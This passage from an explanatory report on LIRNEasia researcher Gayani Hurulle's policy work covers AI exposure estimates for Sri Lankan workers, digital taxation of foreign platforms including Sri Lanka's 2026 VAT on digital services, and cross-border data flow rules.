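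This strongly supports the note's central point, but not Hurulle and Ekanayake's suggestion that it may be safer to assume similar tasks across countries for software engineers than for farmers. Lewandowski and colleagues found the largest differences between countries among managers, professionals and technicians, the broad groups that include software engineers. They left out farmers, so their findings cannot settle the comparison. Clerical workers had the highest exposure in every income group. The IPS estimate is therefore probably most reliable for the 179,290 clerical workers at the highest level of exposure, while its figures for professionals are more likely to be too high.

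The data for South Asia are thin. Sri Lanka's data come from an urban survey of 2012–14, and the figures for India and Bangladesh are predictions from national indicators such as income and internet use. Several survey questions are about email, spreadsheets and programming, so the measure partly reflects how many people use computers at work. Exposure could rise quickly as offices buy computers, even if their basic business stays the same.

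A second test is more reassuring for users of borrowed scores. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) rates the same tasks separately for each country and attributes only 7.3% of the variation in exposure to differences specific to one occupation in one country. This is consistent with the 78%, which concerns gaps between national averages, because the 7.3% is what remains after accounting for each country's average and each occupation's average. The two results suggest that borrowed scores can rank occupations within a country reasonably well but may overstate the country's overall exposure.

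### Planning with rough estimates

Hurulle and Ekanayake call exposure estimates a useful starting point for planning, provided that policymakers keep the assumptions in mind. How much error is tolerable depends on the decision. A rough ranking is enough for a government choosing which workers should get AI training first, and clerks would come near the top of most lists. But to decide how much to set aside for unemployment benefits, a government needs to know how many people will lose their jobs, which can't be determined from exposure scores.

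They first recommend collecting local data on tasks and skills, ideally in national statistical offices' regular surveys. Since that would be slow and expensive, they suggest starting with small studies of particular industries or occupations. Researchers would record what workers do and compare it with O*NET, task lists written by language models, and job advertisements. Such studies could show where international data are good enough and where they are misleading.

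The note gives no costs and does not say which industries should come first. Lewandowski and colleagues needed only 18 questions about people's work. Sri Lanka could add a similar set to its labour force survey, which may be cheaper than building a local O*NET. The questions would not produce a full task list, but they would replace data that are more than a decade old.

Hurulle and Ekanayake also want research on whether workplaces actually adopt AI. Even a score based on local tasks measures only what is technically possible. A firm may not adopt AI because it lacks money or reliable infrastructure, because regulation is unclear, or because its contracts or culture hinder adoption. In the United States, Dominski and colleagues found that increases in exposure strongly correlate with the AI use that workers report. *Global Automation Atlas* offers some evidence from poorer countries too.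 In data from 95 countries, an activity made up a larger share of people's use of Claude where its local exposure score was higher. Users of one chatbot don't represent workers as a whole, so these data cannot replace the workplace studies that Hurulle and Ekanayake recommend. They also call for regular reassessment as AI changes.

### Women and young workers

Hurulle made her remark about women and young people in a June 2026 talk to business leaders at CATALYZE 2026. LIRNEasia reports that she was describing a worldwide expectation and that she also mentioned early findings on IT and outsourced business services, but it does not name the studies she used.

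The evidence on young workers is substantial but disputed. Using US survey data up to June 2026, Dominski and colleagues found that the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation rise in an occupation's exposure to AI. Total employment in these occupations did not fall. The losses were concentrated among young people without degrees, and in office and customer service jobs rather than technical ones. Unemployment among young workers did not rise, which suggests that fewer young people were entering these jobs, not that employers were laying them off.

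Dominski and colleagues do not claim to show that AI caused the decline. They cite Nordic studies that found little effect on young workers, and other studies that attribute the decline to remote work or date it to before ChatGPT. When they accounted for remote work, at least half of the decline remained. The World Bank (2026) reports that South Asia's outsourcing industry adopted AI rapidly and its exports surged, while younger workers with upper-middle skills lost jobs. An industry can therefore grow while offering fewer openings to newcomers.

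The argument about women depends mainly on the jobs they hold. Human Resources Online's *Which jobs might be most at risk of being erased by AI* reports an ILO warning that AI could quickly automate clerical work in low-income countries, where such work is one of the few routes to a better job, especially for women and young people. This explanation fits Lewandowski and colleagues' finding that women were more exposed than men overall, but less exposed than men in similar occupations. Workers aged 16 to 24 were less exposed than those aged 25 to 34 even before the researchers accounted for occupation, so the concern about young people depends more on the hiring evidence than on exposure scores. Hurulle's claim is reasonable as a statement of what many researchers expect, but it is better supported for young people in some countries than for women or for Sri Lanka.

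The audience polls at the event cannot fill that gap. Many participants said that the number of vacancies for existing roles had changed, but LIRNEasia does not report whether it rose or fell. Fewer reported new AI-related roles, and on-the-job training was the most common way of teaching AI skills. LIRNEasia does not give percentages or the number of respondents. Even with those figures, the polls could not show how much of the change in vacancies was due to AI rather than the wider economy, or whether women and young applicants were losing out.

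## Policy arguments on digital tax, data flows and regulation

### Why tax rules miss foreign platforms

Hurulle's work on digital taxation starts from a rule in the income tax law of Sri Lanka and many other countries that a company owes tax only if it has a physical presence there, such as an office. A social network or booking app can earn large sums from a country's residents without one. Hurulle (2023), in *Digital economy & taxation in South and Southeast Asia*, shows that Meta's revenue from the Asia-Pacific rose from USD 12 billion in 2018 to USD 28 billion in 2022. In a television interview covered in LIRNEasia's *Sri Lanka needs policy reforms to align with evolving digital economy* (2024), she said the physical-presence rule left a gap that put local businesses at a disadvantage.

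Hurulle and Bamaramannage (2024), in *Taxing global multinationals for fair competition*, describe Dilan, an imaginary commuter choosing between a local ride-hailing app and a foreign one. The foreign company can offer cheaper rides because it pays less tax. They give no figures, but the effect can be worked out using Sri Lanka's 18% value-added tax (VAT). Suppose Dilan pays LKR 1,000, of which the driver gets 764 and the platform 236. Suppose also that VAT applies only to the platform's share, each platform spends LKR 150 per ride, and income tax is 30% of profit.

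| LKR per ride | Local platform | Foreign platform without VAT | Foreign platform with VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's share of the fare | 236 | 236 | 236 |
| VAT | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Costs | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Profit before income tax | 50 | 86 | 50 |
| Sri Lankan income tax | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Profit after Sri Lankan tax** | **35** | **86** | **50** |

Without VAT, the foreign platform could cut Dilan's fare by LKR 36 and still match its rival's profit before income tax. Charging both platforms VAT narrows the gap in final profit from LKR 51 to LKR 15, and the remaining gap is due to income tax. The foreign company may owe tax on its profit in its home country, so its real advantage could be smaller.

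At a 2023 debate, Hurulle said that PickMe, a Sri Lankan ride-hailing company, wanted digital taxes because, it claimed, it paid more tax than Uber, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Taxing Tech Titans*. PickMe would benefit from a tax on its competitor.

VAT is an indirect tax, which the seller collects but usually passes on to customers. Income tax is a direct tax on profit. Several countries have added another direct tax, the digital services tax, which takes a percentage of a foreign company's local revenue. At Nepal's rate of 2%, it would take LKR 4 of the platform's LKR 200 after VAT. If costs rose to LKR 200, the platform would make no profit and owe no income tax, but it would still owe the LKR 4. The advantage is that a tax office does not have to work out how much of Uber's worldwide spending belongs to Sri Lanka.

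Hurulle and Bamaramannage want the government to use both direct and indirect taxes, and suggest it consider lowering the VAT rate as it adjusts the balance between the two. In the newspaper version, *Bridging the digital tax divide* in the Daily Mirror, they add that indirect taxes supplied 70% of Sri Lanka's tax revenue in 2022.

### The OECD and UN proposals

A government can tax foreign platforms under its own law, or it can join a treaty that reduces the risk of two countries taxing the same income. LIRNEasia studied these options with the South Centre, a Geneva-based intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. In September 2023 they held a closed forum for more than 110 tax officials, according to LIRNEasia's *Digital tax*.

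Sharma and Musibi (2023) described the two treaty proposals in *Policy Options and Revenue Estimates*, written for the South Centre. One, Amount A, comes from the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. It would cover multinationals with global sales above EUR 20 billion and a profit margin above 10%, a group of fewer than 100 companies. A quarter of each company's profit above the 10% margin would be divided among the countries where it sells, in proportion to sales, and each country would tax its share at its normal corporate rate.

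The UN's proposal, Article 12B of its model tax treaty, covers automated digital services such as online advertising, search engines and cloud computing, and applies to companies of any size. Under the gross method, a country taxes every payment for these services, at a suggested rate of 3–4%. Under the net method, it estimates local profit by applying the company's global profit margin to its local sales, then taxes 30% of that profit at the corporate tax rate.

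A hypothetical digital company has global sales of USD 100 billion and profits of USD 30 billion. It makes USD 100 million of its sales in Sri Lanka, and the corporate tax rate is 30%.

| Measure | Calculation | Tax for Sri Lanka (USD) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount A | 25% of the 20 billion above the margin = 5 billion; 0.1% of that = 5 million; × 30% | 1.5 million |
| Digital services tax at 2% | 100 million × 2% | 2 million |
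| Article 12B, net method | 100 million × 30% margin × 30% × 30% | 2.7 million |
| Article 12B, gross method at 3% | 100 million × 3% | 3 million |

Amount A raises the least from this company. Yet Sharma and Musibi estimate that it would bring Sri Lanka USD 29.5 million a year, compared with USD 22.8 million from Article 12B's gross method at 3%, probably because Amount A also covers large companies outside the digital sector. If Article 12B also covered the online services of banks, retailers and telecoms companies, the 3% tax would raise USD 78.4 million.

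That last figure looks high because it implies taxable sales of about USD 2.6 billion, three quarters of the USD 3.47 billion that Hurulle and Bamaramannage cite as the value of Sri Lanka's entire digital economy. The two numbers are defined differently, but the comparison is a reason for caution, as is the South Centre's role as a leading supporter of the UN proposal. Global Solutions Initiative's *Getting an equal piece of the pie* cites research suggesting that a Sri Lankan digital services tax would raise four times as much as the OECD plan. Another South Centre paper, *A Toss Up* (2024), concludes that the result depends largely on a country's economy, the tax rate and the services covered. This conclusion is safer for Sri Lanka, where the ranking changes with the services covered.

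LIRNEasia's *Navigating the digital tax landscape* (2023) asked whose interests the treaty proposals serve. It said that countries in the Global South might gain from Amount A but would be "price takers", with little say over the terms. The entry rules support that description, since the convention needed at least 30 signatories, which together had to be home to at least 60% of the parent companies it covered, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Taxing Tech Titans* (2023). Hurulle said that this made the convention depend on the United States. *Two Pillar Solution for Taxing the Digitalized Economy* (2022) warned that signatories would give up their own digital taxes even on companies that Amount A did not cover.

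In October 2023, LIRNEasia and the South Centre held a debate at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto on whether Global South countries should sign the convention by the end of that year. Hurulle called a multilateral system the "first best solution" but advised them not to sign yet. She argued that their signatures would not bring the convention into force and that they could join later. Signing early would stop them introducing their own digital taxes until the end of 2024.

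She also criticised the UN's alternative as "quite cumbersome and impractical in its current form". Under it, a country would need a treaty with each platform's home country. Mathew Gbonjubola, a Nigerian tax official who co-chaired the UN Tax Committee, doubted that Britain, France or the United States would agree to include Article 12B. On the general problem of needing treaties, Abdul Muheet Chowdhary of the South Centre replied that countries can tax without one. If a platform's home country refused to negotiate, the platform would bear the double taxation. The South Centre later argued for a single UN agreement in *Towards a UN Protocol for Taxing Cross Border Services* (2024).

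Two other panellists favoured signing. Victoria Hyde of the Asia Internet Coalition, whose members include Google and Meta, warned that uncoordinated national taxes could provoke trade sanctions. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa thought countries should sign conditionally, because a large enough bloc could push for higher rates.

Hurulle's case for waiting is strong but incomplete. A country that is home to none of these multinationals could do little to bring the convention into force, but it gains from waiting only if it uses the time to introduce its own tax, which exposes it to the retaliation Hyde described. Chowdhary argued that national taxes had led the United States to negotiate, but his examples included Britain, France and Italy, which have far more bargaining power than Sri Lanka. The tax revenue at stake for Sri Lanka is in the tens of millions of dollars, so a tariff on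 its exports could cost more than the tax raised.

### The 2026 VAT on foreign digital services

Sri Lanka's reform was a VAT, which does not tax foreign platforms' profits. The government first planned it for October 2025, then for April 2026. It then postponed the start to 1 July 2026, according to KPMG's *Further Postponement of Implementation of VAT on Digital Services* (2026). The Speaker of Parliament certified the necessary law on 30 June 2026.

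The tax took effect in July, according to *Digital VAT in Sri Lanka*, an October 2026 column in Daily FT. Not all companies began charging it at once. Daily Mirror's *AWS to charge 18% VAT on unregistered Sri Lankan customers* reports that Amazon's cloud business had told customers about the charge but had not set a date for it.

KPMG's *Sri Lanka* (2026) sets out the final rules. A foreign provider must register if its sales to Sri Lankan customers exceed LKR 60 million in 12 months or LKR 15 million in a quarter. The annual threshold is the same as for local businesses. A customer counts as Sri Lankan if at least two indicators, such as billing address and internet address, show a Sri Lankan location. Education and healthcare services are exempt, and foreign providers do not charge VAT to VAT-registered businesses.

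In 2024 Hurulle and Bamaramannage asked for the law to define clearly how VAT applied to digital services, and for a decision on whether foreign sellers or local banks would collect it. The law makes the sellers collect it. At the Kyoto debate, Hurulle said that officials in India and Nepal had found foreign companies willing to pay digital taxes under light enforcement. That is encouraging for collection from large companies, but the Daily FT columnist expects many smaller providers not to register, and proposes making app stores and online marketplaces collect the tax for the sellers who use them. In LIRNEasia's *How will Sri Lanka's new tax policy impact its digital sector?* (2024), Samarajiva suggested making it simpler for foreign companies to pay.

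The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the tax to raise little revenue, 0.04–0.08% of GDP, or about USD 30–60 million a year. Hurulle and Bamaramannage noted that the IMF neither explained its method nor defined digital services. The case for the tax therefore depends more on fair competition than on revenue, but excluding VAT-registered customers creates a new competition problem.

Suppose a bank needs software that costs LKR 1 million before tax. A local supplier charges LKR 1.18 million with VAT, and a foreign one charges LKR 1 million. An ordinary VAT-registered company could reclaim the LKR 180,000, so both would cost it the same. Banks cannot reclaim all their VAT, so this bank has a reason to buy abroad. For some customers, the exclusion therefore preserves foreign suppliers' advantage, which Hurulle and Bamaramannage wanted to remove. The Daily FT columnist recommends a "reverse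 charge", under which the bank would calculate and pay the VAT on the foreign software itself.

Critics have focused more on start-ups and freelancers. Before the law passed, Sri Lankan business editor Madhusha Thavapalakumar reported in an accountancy magazine that many had learned of the tax from social media and WhatsApp groups. Freelancers who have agreed fixed rates with overseas clients cannot easily pass on a higher software bill. Asela Waidyalankara, a cybersecurity and AI adviser, told Thavapalakumar that taxing a young digital economy would deter growth.

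The final law partly addresses this objection. Foreign providers, not their customers, have to register and file returns, and a VAT-registered start-up pays no VAT on its foreign subscriptions. The cost falls on businesses outside the VAT system, which include many freelancers. A designer with a USD 50 monthly subscription would pay an extra USD 9, which is a nuisance if she earns USD 1,000 a month but a heavier burden if she needs several such tools. There is also a fairness argument for the tax. The Daily FT column *Sri Lanka’s digital tax shift* points out that local technology start-ups were already paying tax while their foreign competitors were not.

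### Moving data across borders

Cross-border data flows raise a similar problem, because a company or ministry may store and process data in a country whose laws its own government does not control. Some governments respond with data localisation, a legal requirement to keep data within their own country.

Hurulle spoke about these choices in Seoul on 18 December 2025, at a workshop run by the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific (UNESCAP) and South Korea's science ministry. According to LIRNEasia's *Gayani Hurulle at UNESCAP workshop on Cross-Border Data Sharing* (2026), she weighed cost and efficiency, which favour sharing data, against sovereignty, privacy, cybersecurity and competition, which governments often cite as reasons to restrict it. The workshop leaned towards sharing. UNESCAP's background note says the workshop would present a pilot project with Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan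 to exchange data for public services, in sectors such as tourism and legal services.

Hurulle said that rules on data flows can vary with the type of data, the sector, whether the holder is public or private, and the purpose of the transfer. LIRNEasia's summary gives few examples, but a hospital shows why a single rule would work badly. Its monthly count of free beds identifies nobody, so sending it abroad carries little privacy risk. A patient's scan is personal and comes from a sensitive sector, but sending it to a specialist in Singapore for a second opinion is easier to justify than selling it to an advertiser. If the state owns the hospital, the government may also worry about depending on a foreign company to keep the hospital running.

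A detailed system like this requires someone to classify the data, and a small clinic may not know which rule applies. A blanket localisation rule is easier to follow and enforce, but it could rule out cheaper foreign storage and the second opinion from Singapore. The summary of Hurulle's talk does not specify which restrictions she thought were justified, so it is better evidence of how she would analyse a rule than of which rules she supports.

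The talk drew on LIRNEasia's research in South Asia. The think tank's *Data without borders* (2024) announced a study of data flows among Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, Nepal and Sri Lanka, as part of a network brought together by the World Bank. The partners include ICRIER, which also worked on the Indian schooling survey. ICRIER's *Enabling Cross-Border Data Flows within BBINS* says the project will assess how regulation affects data flows and help the five governments discuss a regional network for the free flow of data.

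The announcement lists possible benefits, including cheaper remittances, health records that work in more than one country, easier recognition of qualifications and shorter waits for goods at borders. It also cites the low level of trade within South Asia, which makes up only 5% of the region's total trade, compared with 25% in Southeast Asia. These figures don't show how much of the problem is due to data rules. Tariffs, poor transport links and political disputes could also keep trade low, and easier data flows would not remove them.

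Sri Lanka has relaxed its data rules. The 2025 amendment to its Personal Data Protection Act lets organisations decide case by case where to store and process personal data, according to officials quoted in Biometric Update's *Sri Lanka nods Personal Data Protection Act amendments*. Hans Wijayasuriya, the president's chief adviser on the digital economy, said that organisations could choose between in-country, "sovereign" and public cloud services based on the sensitivity of the data, cost and access to AI. Waruna Sri Dhanapala, then acting head of the Data Protection Authority, said that public bodies in particular would have more choice of cost-effective technology.

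This is close to the approach Hurulle described in Seoul, although nothing in the officials' account suggests that she influenced it. It relies heavily on each organisation's judgement. A ministry with a tight budget has an incentive to classify its data as less sensitive so it can use a cheaper service. The Authority would have to check such decisions, but Wijayasuriya said the law would not be fully operational until the Authority had staff.

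### Online safety, data protection and AI policy

No public statement by Hurulle was found on the Online Safety Act, the Personal Data Protection Act, Sri Lanka's AI strategy or international AI governance. Her colleagues have spoken on several of these subjects.

Samarajiva wrote LIRNEasia's 2025 submission on the Online Safety Act, a 2024 law on harmful online content, after the justice ministry invited comments on amending it. He argued that the drafters did not understand how content goes viral on social media, according to LIRNEasia's *Digital rights Sri Lanka Archives*. He also objected to the law's limits on free expression and its vaguely defined offences, and he wanted it to match existing laws where possible. On data protection, he took part in an October 2025 panel on building a culture of security and privacy in schools, workplaces and government, according to LIRNEasia's *Digital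 Economy Archives*.

Merl Chandana, who leads LIRNEasia's team on data, algorithms and policy, said in a Sri Lankan newspaper in December 2025 that the country urgently needed to move from discussion to implementation on AI policy. He argued that it was a mistake to treat the risks as distant because sectors such as health, retail and finance were already using AI.

Hurulle's closest recorded involvement in these debates is the session she moderated at the Internet Governance Forum Sri Lanka in September 2026. Ameresekere reports that, besides AI and labour law, the panellists discussed the government's 2030 targets for the digital economy, digital payments and new kinds of loans for people in emerging forms of work. They also discussed ICANN's efforts to bring new voices into internet governance. Hurulle's own recorded argument about poorer countries' influence over international rules is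 the one she made about tax in Kyoto.
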